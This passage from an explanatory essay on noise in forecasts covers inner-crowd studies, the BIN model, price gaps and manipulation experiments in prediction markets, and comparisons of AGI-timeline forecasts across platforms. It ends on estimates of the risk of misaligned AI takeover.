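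Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a second opinion people form by arguing against their first is worth about half as much as someone else's opinion. Critics replied that people leave many answers unchanged unless told to change them, and that the advantage of the instruction to argue against the first answer disappears with measures of accuracy that don't depend on how many answers stay the same. The small gain among students who weren't given that instruction is also weak evidence that their opinions were steady, since they might have remembered their first answers.

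The largest experiment of this kind took place in a Dutch casino chain, where visitors could win a share of €100,000 by guessing the number of objects in a giant transparent champagne glass. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analyzed nearly 1.2 million guesses from three annual contests, each lasting seven weeks. About 60,000 people in each contest guessed more than once. The organizers released no information about the contents during a contest, so news can't explain why people changed their guesses, though players could talk to one another or think of a better method.

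Van Dolder and van den Assem split the error of each guess, on a logarithmic scale, into the error of the whole crowd, the player's own stable error and noise. This is the same model as for forecasts, with bias added as a separate term. When they removed the effect of learning by averaging each player's guesses in random order, the variance of the stable error was about twice that of the noise, so reliability was about 0.67, the same as for the students' earnings expectations in 2016.

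The correlation between a player's first two guesses was over 0.8 when the player submitted both at once, but about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. The researchers estimated that the part of the correlation that fades with time halved about every eight days, so less than a tenth of it would remain after four weeks. Occasion noise can therefore last for days. A player who overestimates the size of the glass on Monday may well do the same on Tuesday, and in a retest after one day, much of that error would look like settled opinion. However, players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't.

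These results can also be expressed in people. Averaging an unlimited number of one person's guesses removes all the noise and leaves the variance of the stable errors. Averaging guesses from several people reduces both the noise and the stable errors. The number of people whose average is as good as one person's unlimited guesses is:

equivalent people = 1 + noise variance / variance of stable errors = 1 / reliability

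With a reliability of 0.67, averaging unlimited guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.5 people. Allowing for the longest possible delays between guesses, van Dolder and van den Assem put the number between 1.75 and 1.99, which implies a reliability between 0.50 and 0.57. The students' reliability of 0.59 for 2015 would give 1.7. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports that asking other people typically helps more than asking the same person again, which is a reason to ask more people when the goal is accurate forecasts. Reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.67 also mean that noise made up a third to a half of the variance between the casino guesses.

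### Using outcomes to separate noise from information

Retests can't show whether people's stable opinions are accurate. The BIN (bias, information and noise) model can do this when the outcomes are known. Satopää developed it with Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, and applied it to the IARPA tournament. The model uses the probabilities that two groups of forecasters gave for the same yes-or-no questions, along with the outcomes. The main analysis uses the forecasts people held 30 days before each question was settled. The researchers coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time.

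The model starts from an imaginary total of all the evidence about an event, including evidence that has yet to appear. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has only a reading of this total, which comes from part of the relevant evidence and possibly from irrelevant evidence that they take to be relevant. The model defines its three parts by comparing the readings with the totals across many questions:

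bias = average reading − average total

information = covariance of the readings with the totals

noise = variance of the readings − information

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The totals have a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise has no upper limit.

In another version of the coin game, the forecaster sees two flips before he gives the probability of two heads, but only one of those flips is from the real pair. He believes that both are real, so he answers 100% if he sees two heads and 0% otherwise. His average answer is 25%, which is correct, so he has no bias. The variance of his answers is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625, because he is often certain but wrong. The difference, 0.125, is his noise, which is twice his information.

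A researcher without the outcomes would see only the variance of 0.1875. Knowing the outcomes makes it possible to check whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The events in the real model happen only once, so the model pools many questions and finds the values of bias, information and noise that best fit all the forecasts and outcomes together.

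Once the model has these values for both groups, it divides the difference between their Brier scores into three parts. The size of each part depends on the order in which one removes the faults. Suppose one group knows nothing and answers 0% or 100% at random, for a Brier score of 0.5, while the other is always right and scores 0. Removing the first group's noise would leave them answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, and giving them full information would then lower the score to 0. But if they got the information first, the extreme noise would keep their answers random and their score at 0.5, so removing the noise would get credit for the whole 0.5. The researchers average over all possible orders, which here credits noise with 0.375 and information with 0.125.

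The tournament organizers had tried three ways of improving forecasts. They gave some people a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning, put some people into teams that could debate their forecasts, and at the end of each year put the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own. The table shows how much each method reduced the Brier score relative to the comparison group, according to Satopää and his colleagues, and how much of that reduction came from lower noise.

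| Comparison | From less noise | From less bias | From more information | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 89% |
| Training, for people in teams | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 82% |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 59% |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 45% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 51% |
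| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% | 50% |

Lower noise was the largest part of every gain. This surprised the researchers in the case of training, which they had designed to reduce biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen. They suspect it worked by teaching people to use numbers more consistently, for example by noticing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Superforecasters also had much more information than untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32), but the difference in noise was larger (0.28 against 1.02). However, superforecasters were chosen for their good scores, which very noisy forecasters would rarely get, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could become a superforecaster by learning to be less noisy.

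Noise also makes people look overconfident. Adding random error to well-founded probabilities puts them too far from the base rate on average, so events given a 90% probability happen less than 90% of the time. In the BIN model, this kind of overconfidence is noise, and "bias" means probabilities that are generally too high or too low. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, had already tested a related prediction, that averaging estimates which differ only by independent errors may give well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the events happen.

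Noise in the BIN model is broader than occasion noise because it includes anything that makes forecasts vary without helping to predict the outcome. A forecaster with a firm but worthless theory of Syrian politics is therefore noisy even if she gives the same answer every day, whereas a retest would count her theory as stable disagreement. For untrained individuals, the model estimates noise at 0.91 and information at 0.34, so about 73% of the variance in their readings was noise. That is far more than the third to a half in the casino. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but we would expect a gap in this direction if many people have settled opinions that don't help them forecast.

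### What the model assumes

The BIN model assumes that the hidden totals and readings follow a normal distribution, and that the questions are independent and have the same base rate. It also assumes that all members of a group have the same expected bias, information and noise, so its results describe groups and not individuals. Finally, it assumes that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for them, and the model could no longer separate bias, information and noise.

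Satopää and his colleagues checked some of these assumptions. Across pairs of tournament questions, the average correlation between people's forecasts was only 0.12, so treating the questions as independent was reasonable. In simulations, moderate violations of the assumptions did little harm. More generally, the noise term may absorb whatever the model fails to describe. To test for this, the researchers ran an experiment in which people predicted how computer players would behave in a game of cooperation and betrayal. They added information by showing some people more rounds of play, noise by randomly changing a few moves, and bias by sometimes showing cooperation as betrayal but never the reverse. The model correctly detected all three.

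The model requires many resolved questions. The tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, none of them open for more than 180 days. A survey about HLMI has no outcome to enter into the model. One could apply the model to short-term questions about AI, such as benchmark scores or release dates, but the answers to many of these depend on the same pace of progress. If progress speeds up, dozens of questions may resolve "yes" together, and a hundred questions might provide little more information than ten. The researchers give macroeconomic forecasts as an example where this kind of dependence requires a different version of the model.

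### How far the benchmark applies to AI

People's judgments vary a good deal even when there is no news and money is at stake, and AI forecasters are probably no exception. Judging by the casino guesses and the earnings expectations, a retest reliability between 0.5 and 0.7 would be normal. But reliability is higher when people disagree more with each other, and experts on AI disagree enormously, so their reliability should be above this range if their noise is no larger than other people's.

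There are reasons to expect more noise, though. Vul and Pashler suggested that their result arose because people hold a range of possible answers in mind and draw one from it when asked. If so, people who are more uncertain should give noisier answers. A researcher who thinks HLMI could come in 5 years or in 80 has a wide range to draw from. But experts who have published a forecast or argued for it in public may be steadier, because they remember the figure and have a reputation to protect.

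The noise of 11 to 16 percentage points in the Vul and Pashler questions doesn't carry over to probabilities near zero. If someone's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI rose from 2% to 6%, it would change by only 4 percentage points, but the odds would more than triple.

The eight-day half-life of lingering noise in the casino makes it even harder to choose an interval for retests about AI. A retest after two days would still miss much of the noise. After a month, most of the lingering noise would have faded, but forecasters may have read about several new AI models.

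The tournament results are the least safe to apply to AI forecasts, because bias may matter more for AI than it did in the tournament. By the model's estimate, removing all noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half, and removing all bias would have cut them by about a quarter. Those estimates are for geopolitical questions a month before they closed, on which most groups expected too much change and superforecasters showed almost no bias. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated change in AI by more than anyone else. Their caution about change may well have helped them in the tournament but hurt them on AI, and reducing noise would not have corrected that bias.

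## The same question on two prediction markets

A market price combines the judgments of many people, so some of their individual noise cancels out. It is hard to tell from one market how much is left. If a contract goes from 30 to 35 cents, the buyers may have had relevant information, or one person may have bought on a hunch. A second market on the same event offers a comparison. In principle the two prices should match, because traders can make money from any difference between them.

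### Why the prices should agree

Suppose a YES share in some event costs 60 cents on one site and 66 cents on another. A NO share on the second site then costs about 34 cents, since a YES and a NO share together always pay a dollar. A trader who buys YES on the first site and NO on the second pays about 94 cents and gets a dollar whether or not the event happens. Economists call this riskless profit arbitrage. The trade raises the price of YES on the first site and lowers it on the second. If enough people make it, the two prices end up equal.

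In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, a study of price gaps between sites, Gebele and Matthes (2026) assume a 1.5% fee on Kalshi, no fee on Polymarket's current system and a one-cent difference between the buying and selling price on each. These trading costs would take roughly two of the six cents in the example.

The wait is often a bigger obstacle. Neither site redeems the other's shares, so the trader can't exchange the bundle for a dollar and has to hold both halves until the event is settled. A profit of 4 cents on 96 is excellent over a week, but over three years it is only about 1.4% a year, and the trader could probably do better with government bonds.

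Waiting can also distort a single price. A second paper by Gebele and Matthes, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), gives the example of Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?". For months the NO shares cost about 96 cents, which seems to imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming. But buying NO at that price would earn only 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, so few people had much reason to push the price higher. The paper treats a price as the probability multiplied by a discount that depends on how long the buyer must wait for the payout. On Polymarket, the prices of near-certain contracts were further below the probability when the contracts had longer left to run. Adjusting for the estimated discount removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern.

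Kalshi pays interest on money tied up in its contracts, and the prices of its near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar. So traders with the same beliefs could produce different prices on two sites. If traders on both sites were 99% sure that something would not happen, YES might cost 4 cents on a site that pays no interest and 1 cent on one that does. The gap is only three points, but it is 1.4 in log-odds, which would look like a serious disagreement in a survey.

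Better evidence about waiting comes from a single site, where the traders, fees and rules are the same. Polymarket often splits an event with several possible winners into a YES/NO market for each one. If the candidates are A, B and C, NO on A plus NO on B is worth the same as YES on C plus a dollar. Polymarket lets traders convert the NO shares into the YES share and cash immediately, but not the reverse. A trader can therefore take the profit at once when the NO shares are too cheap, but when the YES shares are too cheap, they generally have to hold a YES share on every candidate until the event is settled.

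Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, 2026) looked for both kinds of mispricing in sampled hours between mid-April and mid-May 2026. They found 2,098 episodes in which the YES shares were too cheap and only 36 in which the NO shares were. The data are observational, but a difference that large is hard to explain unless being able to cash in early matters a great deal.

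Mispricing is very rare where traders don't have to wait at all. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) checked whether YES and NO in the same basketball market ever cost less than a dollar together. They found seven cases in 3,042 markets, lasting a median of 3.6 seconds, about as short as their data could show.

Thin trading and different groups of traders can also keep prices apart. Kalshi mainly serves Americans, while Polymarket is open to much of the world and takes cryptocurrency. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studies who trades on Kalshi and on PredictIt, an older American site that limited each person to $850 per contract. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male, and half were under 30. But people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the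 direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. Party loyalty mattered more on PredictIt in 2016, where registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans placed 58%. Crane and Strumpf think the cap was responsible, because traders who cared only about profit couldn't bet enough to set the price.

This suggests that two crowds of very different people can arrive at similar prices as long as some of them can bet heavily. In the 2024 presidential race, the four markets without PredictIt's cap had daily Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while PredictIt scored 0.219. These scores all depend on a single outcome, so they mostly reflect how much probability each site gave to Trump. Volume matters too. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House districts opened six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total. The model from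 the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored better than Kalshi on those districts, but not in the larger races.

### Matching 100,000 events across ten sites

To find out how large the gaps are in practice, Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten prediction markets, covering 2018 to August 2025. Matching the events was difficult because each site writes its own questions and rules. Comparing every pair would have meant billions of comparisons, so they kept only pairs from different sites, in the same subject category and with overlapping dates. A language model then turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they kept the 20 most similar candidates for each event. Another model compared the rules of each remaining pair to assess whether the two contracts would pay out in the same circumstances. When the researchers checked samples by hand, fewer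 than 2% of the matches were false.

About 6% of the events had a match on another site. This figure includes pairs where one contract is a narrower version of the other, such as "Trump wins" and "Trump wins at least 300 electoral votes", so exact duplicates are rarer. The matched events stayed open for several weeks, whereas the median event overall lasted little more than a day. About 8% of Polymarket's events had a match, compared with 2% of Kalshi's, mainly because Kalshi lists so many events.

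The researchers could reconstruct prices and trading costs for seven of the ten sites. They compared what a bundle like the one above would have cost with the dollar it would have paid. The gap was smaller in pairs with more trading, but even in the most heavily traded pairs it was typically 2–4% after allowing for costs.

Their main example is the 2024 presidential election, since it was the most heavily traded event any of these sites had listed. Before election night, Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for a Trump victory differed by about 3 cents on average after trading costs, and the gap reached 7 cents for sustained periods. Near even odds, 3 cents is 0.12 in log-odds and 7 cents is 0.28.

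The two contracts were only near-duplicates, though. Polymarket's paid out when the major news organizations called the race for Trump, and Kalshi's paid out when he was inaugurated. Polymarket's contract should have been worth slightly more, because a winner can die or be kept from office in the eleven weeks between. The chance of that was perhaps 1% for a 78-year-old candidate. That might explain some of a 3-cent gap in Polymarket's favor, but it cannot explain a 7-cent gap, or any gap in the other direction. A trader who held both contracts also had to wait for the inauguration to collect any payout from Kalshi.

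### Are the gaps noise?

Gebele and Matthes conclude that the gaps are "structural", meaning that they come from how the markets work and not from different beliefs about the event. Their best evidence is that in most of the pairs where arbitrage was possible nearly all the time, one site had the higher price for most of the period that both markets were open. If the prices differed only because of random trades from minute to minute, they would cross repeatedly.

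An estimate of the noise between two markets should exclude any lasting difference between them. Suppose that one market is above the other by 3, 5, 2, 4 and 1 points on five days, an average gap of 3 points. Applying the half-mean-squared-difference formula to the raw gaps gives a noise standard deviation of 2.3 points. Subtracting the average gap first, and therefore dividing by four instead of five, gives 1.1 points. The raw figure is higher because it includes the average gap, which may come from different rules, different interest or a settled difference of opinion between the crowds, none of which is noise.

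Still, their evidence doesn't rule out that beliefs or chance contribute to the lasting part. They argue that different beliefs can't explain the election gap because everyone had the same information, but people with the same information often disagree. Crane and Strumpf note that in the fall of 2024 the markets gave Trump a chance of winning 5 to 10 points higher than the leading polling models did, although anyone could read the same polls.

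The matching is another weak point, because the language model was told to ignore contrived edge cases and to give contracts the benefit of the doubt when their rules left something out. This is sensible for elections, where the winner is rarely in dispute, but for vaguer events the edge cases may be a large part of what traders are betting on. Some of the "equivalent" pairs may therefore have different prices for good reason. A check of how contracts were settled found one false match, about the highest temperature in New York. Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport.

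Fees and lock-up also explain only why a gap survives, not how it arose or why one particular site has the higher price. If a large careless bet pushed up the price on Kalshi and nobody found it worthwhile to correct it, Kalshi would stay higher for weeks. The gap would look structural in the data, but its size and direction would be accidental. Whether this happens depends on how long a random trade can affect a price, which we can't learn from price records alone because we don't know which trades were random.

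### Making random bets on purpose

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem by making the random trades themselves. They worked on Manifold, one of the play-money sites that Gebele and Matthes left out on the grounds that their prices don't reflect real financial risk. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they took 817 markets, of which 103 were about AI, more than any other topic. They assigned each market at random to one of three groups. In one group they bought YES until the price had risen 5 percentage points, in another they bought NO until it had fallen 5 points, and they left the third group alone.

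Such bets were cheap. Manifold sets prices with a formula based on the number of YES and NO shares in a common pool, so each purchase moves the price. With 1,000 of each in the pool, moving a price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 units of play money, which was worth roughly a dollar in charitable donations at the time. The researchers skipped any market where the bet would have cost more than 200 units.

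Their bets contained no information, so traders who knew what an event was worth should have reversed the price changes, but they did so only in part. The bets opened a 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, with a standard error of 1.4 for the last figure. Prices recovered about 25% of the push in the first week and only another 6% in the following three weeks.

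Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. Someone who sees a market at 55% may take that as a sign that others know something, and move their own estimate toward it. In simulations where traders ignored the price when forming their beliefs, the market reversed about 40% of a push to the price with 11 traders and 82% with 61. When traders adopted the current price as their own belief, the market reversed none of the push.

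In the experiment, markets with at least the median number of traders recovered 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% for the others. The markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, about 76 of them, recovered 47%, compared with 23% for the rest. A second forecast gives traders something to check a price against, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096), and questions that appear on both sites probably attract more attention anyway. Such pairs are also less useful for measuring noise if Manifold's traders correct their price by looking at Metaculus, because the two forecasts will then agree partly through copying and share any error in the Metaculus figure.

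The experiment gives an estimate of noise. If two identical markets each receive one random push of 5 points, up or down, about 3.45 points of each push remain after 30 days. Half the time the pushes go the same way and the two prices agree, and half the time the prices differ by 6.9 points. The mean squared difference is 23.8. Half of that, 11.9, is the variance of the noise, so the standard deviation is 3.45 points. A single bet of a dollar or two produces this much noise, and a market gets many trades over its lifetime from people with no special information. One uncorrected bet can produce a gap as large as the 2–4% that Gebele and Matthes found, and the gap can last for weeks.

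It is less clear whether that applies to their real-money sites. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. This time they moved prices by 4 points, so the gap between the two groups started at 8 points and was 4.6 after six days. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the play-money markets, but with so few markets the difference is uncertain.

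None of these markets was nearly as large as Polymarket's election market, where moving the price by several points would have been very expensive. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size would last longer in a very large market, because it would be more expensive to reverse and more convincing to other traders. Nobody has tested this. They also excluded markets that would not settle by the end of 2025, because very long-running markets are less typical of other platforms, though they noted that such markets may be easier to move. Many questions about advanced AI take that long to settle.

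### Trades compared with stated beliefs

Another way to get two forecasts from a market is to ask its traders for their own probabilities. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) did this with 535 volunteers in the third year of the IARPA forecasting tournament. The volunteers traded on 113 geopolitical questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Before the site confirmed an order, the trader had to estimate the probability of the event. The same people traded and gave estimates while seeing the same prices, so a difference between the market's forecast and their estimates can't come from separate crowds or separate information.

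The correlation between the price in a person's order and the probability they stated was 0.66. This is similar to the retest reliabilities for casino guesses and earnings expectations, but it measures something different. A buyer wants to pay less than they think a share is worth, so the price in an order isn't a direct statement of belief. The correlation also covers 113 questions, some with obviously low probabilities and some with high ones, which makes it higher than it would be for a single question. In 16% of the orders, people accepted a price at which they should have expected to lose money, given their stated probability. This was more common when they were closing an old position than opening a new one, so some of these orders were probably a way of taking a profit early.

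To compare the accuracy of the two methods, the researchers had to combine the stated beliefs into one forecast. A simple average was less accurate than the market price. They then kept only the most recent fifth of the answers, gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result away from 50%. They based these choices on earlier years of the tournament, so they weren't fitting them to the results. The combined beliefs were then slightly more accurate than prices, though the difference could be due to chance. The average of the combined beliefs and the price was significantly more accurate than the price alone, and it did better on 85% of the questions.

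Their scores also show how far apart the two forecasts were. These are Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version described earlier. On this scale, the formula for the noise variance of two forecasts simplifies to their average score minus the score of the average forecast.

| Part of each question's life | Score of prices | Score of combined beliefs | Score of their average | Standard deviation of noise |
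|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.227 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 9 points |
| First half | 0.271 | 0.232 | 0.240 | 11 points |
| Second half | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.181 | 8 points |

The last column, calculated from the scores, is probably too high as a measure of noise. Combined beliefs were more extreme than prices by design, so part of the difference is systematic. But the column also misses any error shared by both forecasts, and there must have been some, since the traders were looking at the market price when they stated their beliefs. It is still striking that one group of people can produce two forecasts of the same event that typically differ by more than 10 points.

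The gap was largest early on, when the outcome was furthest away and prices were least accurate. Dana and colleagues found only weak support for the explanation that traders didn't want to tie up their funds for months, as in the Second Coming market. If that were the main problem, it would distort prices in a regular way that could be corrected. But the beliefs were more accurate early on mainly because they better separated the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The traders seem to have known things that their trades didn't reflect.

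The beliefs were also more useful when the gap between the best buying and selling prices was large, which is a sign of thin trading. The last price in such a market may be days old or set by one person. The ten most active traders placed a third of all orders, so even a market with hundreds of members can depend on a few of them.

Dana and colleagues mention a design that would separate these effects better, in which a second group trades in its own market and the researchers average the two prices. Their study doesn't include that comparison. If researchers randomly assigned traders to two such markets with the same rules, fees and waiting time, there would be no institutional reason for the prices to differ. Neither group could be allowed to see or trade in the other's market, or arbitrage would remove the differences the researchers wanted to measure.

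## Questions about advanced AI that appear on several platforms

The platforms did not set up their duplicate questions about AI to measure noise. Nobody kept the two groups of forecasters apart or made sure that the rules matched, so a researcher first has to work out how much of each gap between forecasts comes from something other than noise.

### The questions and their rules

The clearest exact duplicate concerns the arrival of the first "general AI system". Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open since August 2020. A single system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which human judges try to identify it as an AI, assemble a complicated model Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. A public demonstration, a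 credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts is enough to resolve the question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a copy with the same resolution rule.

The closest pair of real-money questions is on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. Kalshi's contract has been listed with the US regulator since January 2024 under the name "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", according to the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024). Kalshi relies on OpenAI alone to verify the outcome. Polymarket's rule, which appears in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), also allows for "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket, a site that grades how clearly contracts define their outcomes, gave this one a C, partly because the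 rule doesn't cover conflicts between the sources. The two contracts are near-duplicates rather than exact duplicates, because they might settle differently if an OpenAI executive said in an interview that the company more or less had AGI and newspapers called that an announcement.

Other pairs of questions differ more. Kalshi also has a contract on an announcement of AGI by any company, and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reprints its stricter rule, under which describing a system as "AGI-level" does not count. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* sounds like a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, but its creator chose to rely on expert consensus instead of Metaculus's criteria. Traders had pointed out that those criteria would exclude a system trained on questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and that no developer would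 bother to leave those questions out of the training data. Another Manifold market is about whether AGI and superintelligence will arrive within six months of each other, and monthly polls of Manifold's users decide the answer. The polls don't define AGI, and a third of respondents already believed that a weak form of it existed when the market opened.

| Question | Forecasts | Match |
|---|---|---|
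| Date of the first general AI system | Metaculus: November 2030 (by July 2026); Manifold: May 2036 (spring 2026) | Exact |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi, from Solflare: 15% (spring 2026); Polymarket, from ClearMarket: 12% (3 June 2026) | Near: different sources for the outcome |
| AGI announcement before 2030 | Kalshi, from Solflare: 44% for OpenAI; from Solflare: 71% for any company | Near: more companies, stricter wording |

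The dates of the prices matter as much as the contracts' rules. A contract with a fixed deadline should lose value as months pass without the event. If the risk is the same every month, a 15% chance with eight and a half months left becomes 12.5% with seven months left. So if Kalshi's price is from mid-April, the passage of time explains nearly all of its difference from Polymarket's price in June.

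Forecasts of dates can also change quickly. Longterm Wiki's copies of the Metaculus page show that the median forecast for general AI moved from April 2033 on 26 February 2026 to September 2032 on 15 March. Because the median can shift by seven months in 17 days, comparisons between platforms should use forecasts recorded on the same day.

### Where one gap comes from

The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of general AI are a good pair to compare because they use the same definition. Longterm Wiki reports the Metaculus forecast closest in date to Manifold's, which was September 2032 as of 15 March 2026. Manifold's predicted date is three years and eight months later. Counted from March 2026, the waits are 6.5 and 10.2 years, a difference of 0.45 log-years. If that difference were all noise, the pair formula would give a standard deviation of 0.32.

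However, the two sites report different statistics. Metaculus gives a median, meaning the event is equally likely to happen before or after that date. Manifold labels its figure "expected", which suggests a mean, and a small chance of a very late date raises a mean much more than a median. (The Information's report that Manifold traders were evenly split around 2036 may come from this market, in which case it mistook a mean for a median.) The Metaculus forecast was lopsided in October 2025. Its median was June 2033, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045, less than five years before the median but twelve years after it.

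We can estimate a Metaculus mean from these figures by assuming a bell curve in log-years, since the quartiles are almost equally far from the median on that scale. Manifold's scale stops at 2100, so we count later dates as 2100. The September 2032 median and the same spread then give a mean of about 2040. By this measure, Metaculus was about three and a half years later than Manifold rather than earlier. The difference falls to about 0.3 log-years and the noise estimate to about 0.2.

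Some of the remaining gap comes from traders not keeping up with the news. The same Manifold market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, stood at January 2036 in April 2025 and at May 2036 a year later. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus median moved from April 2030 to September 2032. The same calculation for early 2025 gives a Metaculus mean of 2037 or 2038, only one or two years after Manifold's figure. Perhaps half of the later gap therefore arose because Manifold's price barely changed while Metaculus moved. This part of the gap is a difference in information, because a price that nobody revisits reflects what traders knew when they last traded.

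The remaining gap of one or two years could come from differences in the forecasters or their incentives. Manifold's copy of the question had about 23 traders, while Metaculus had some 1,800 forecasters. A Manifold trader who thinks the date is wrong has to tie up play money for perhaps a decade to profit from correcting it, whereas a Metaculus member can enter a new forecast. A single careless bet could also explain the gap. Manifold's scale covers at least 75 years, so if it is linear, moving the price by 5 percentage points changes the expected date by nearly four years. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, more than two thirds of such a price change remained a month later.

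We can't separate these causes with one pair. If all the remaining difference were noise, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 log-years, or roughly one year in a ten-year wait. This is an upper limit only on noise that the two forecasts don't share, and Manifold's traders may have copied some errors from Metaculus. The estimate also depends on the shape assumed for the Metaculus distribution, because its latest dates have a large effect on the mean.

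### Checking linked questions against each other

A forecast can also be compared with one implied by other forecasts. By July 2026, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, a less demanding milestone without the robotics test, and 8 November 2030 for general AI. These dates are 38 months apart, but on a separate Metaculus question the median time from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Superintelligence ought to take at least as long to arrive as general AI, so the second figure looks too short. The mismatch was larger earlier, when the two dates were April 2026 and January 2031, 57 months apart, and the median on the separate question was about 26 months.

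Part of the explanation is that medians don't subtract. Suppose a forecaster thinks three scenarios are equally likely:

| Scenario | Weakly general AI | General AI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, slow progress | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| Early start, fast progress | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
| Late start | 2035 | 2037 | 2 |
| Median | 2028 | 2032 | 2 |

The median dates are four years apart but the median gap is two years, even though the forecaster has made no mistake and would give the same three medians tomorrow. Means don't have this problem, because the mean gap equals the difference between the mean dates. In the example, the mean dates are 2030 and two thirds of the way through 2032, and the mean gap is two years and eight months. A fair check therefore requires the means or, better, the forecaster's joint distribution for both dates. Metaculus publishes a separate distribution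 for each question. These don't show whether people expect a late start to come with slow progress.

On the direct question, there was a 25% chance that superintelligence would arrive more than 117 months (nine years and nine months) after weak AGI. Weak AGI had not arrived by the middle of 2026, so a gap that long must end after the spring of 2036. But Metaculus put only a 25% chance on general AI arriving after October 2036. If "superintelligent" and "general" meant the same thing, consistency between these forecasts would require weak AGI to arrive almost immediately after the middle of 2026 in nearly every scenario where general AI came late. The gap implied by the direct question therefore looks too short at the median and too long at the upper quartile.

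A stricter definition of superintelligence would explain the long upper quartile but make the short median harder to understand. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that different people answered the questions. The direct question had 357 forecasters, while the two date questions had about 1,800 and 1,900. Some people may also have updated one forecast and forgotten another. Metaculus's points and its small pool of AI forecasters give people little reason to find and correct inconsistencies.

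casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, set up the direct question. A similar one, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), has a "superintelligent oracle" as its endpoint. In October 2025 the medians were 32.6 months for superintelligent AI and 22.4 months for the oracle. If an oracle is a system that only answers questions, it should come first, so the order makes sense. The ten-month difference mixes the definition with any noise.

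Checks on probabilities are simpler, because a broad event can't be less likely than a narrower event it includes. By July 2026, Metaculus gave a 0.5% chance that people would upload a human mind before AGI, and a 4.5% chance that they would have done so by five years after it. The second event includes the first, so the two forecasts are consistent. Metaculus also gave an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation would own the group that first develops AGI, and an 11% chance that the group would belong to a government project, which leaves 2% for universities, charities and the like. Such checks are easy to pass, so passing them is weak evidence that the forecasts contain little noise.

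Kalshi's prices in the table pass the same kind of test, because they make an announcement by any company at least as likely as one by OpenAI, as they should. But the any-company prices look odd in another way. Solflare shows them at 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement during 2029 if no company has announced AGI before then, but only a 7% chance during 2030 if there has still been none. Few traders can believe that the rate will fall so steeply. The latest contract ties up money for an extra year, which lowers its price for the reasons described in the previous section. Noise could also have lowered it, and three prices are too few to determine which it was.

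### The 25% and the 2%

Questions about catastrophe produce much larger gaps. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, would take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. A reader objected that Metaculus put the risk at 2–2.5%. Samotsvety's odds are 13 to 16 times as high, a difference of 2.6 to 2.8 in log-odds.

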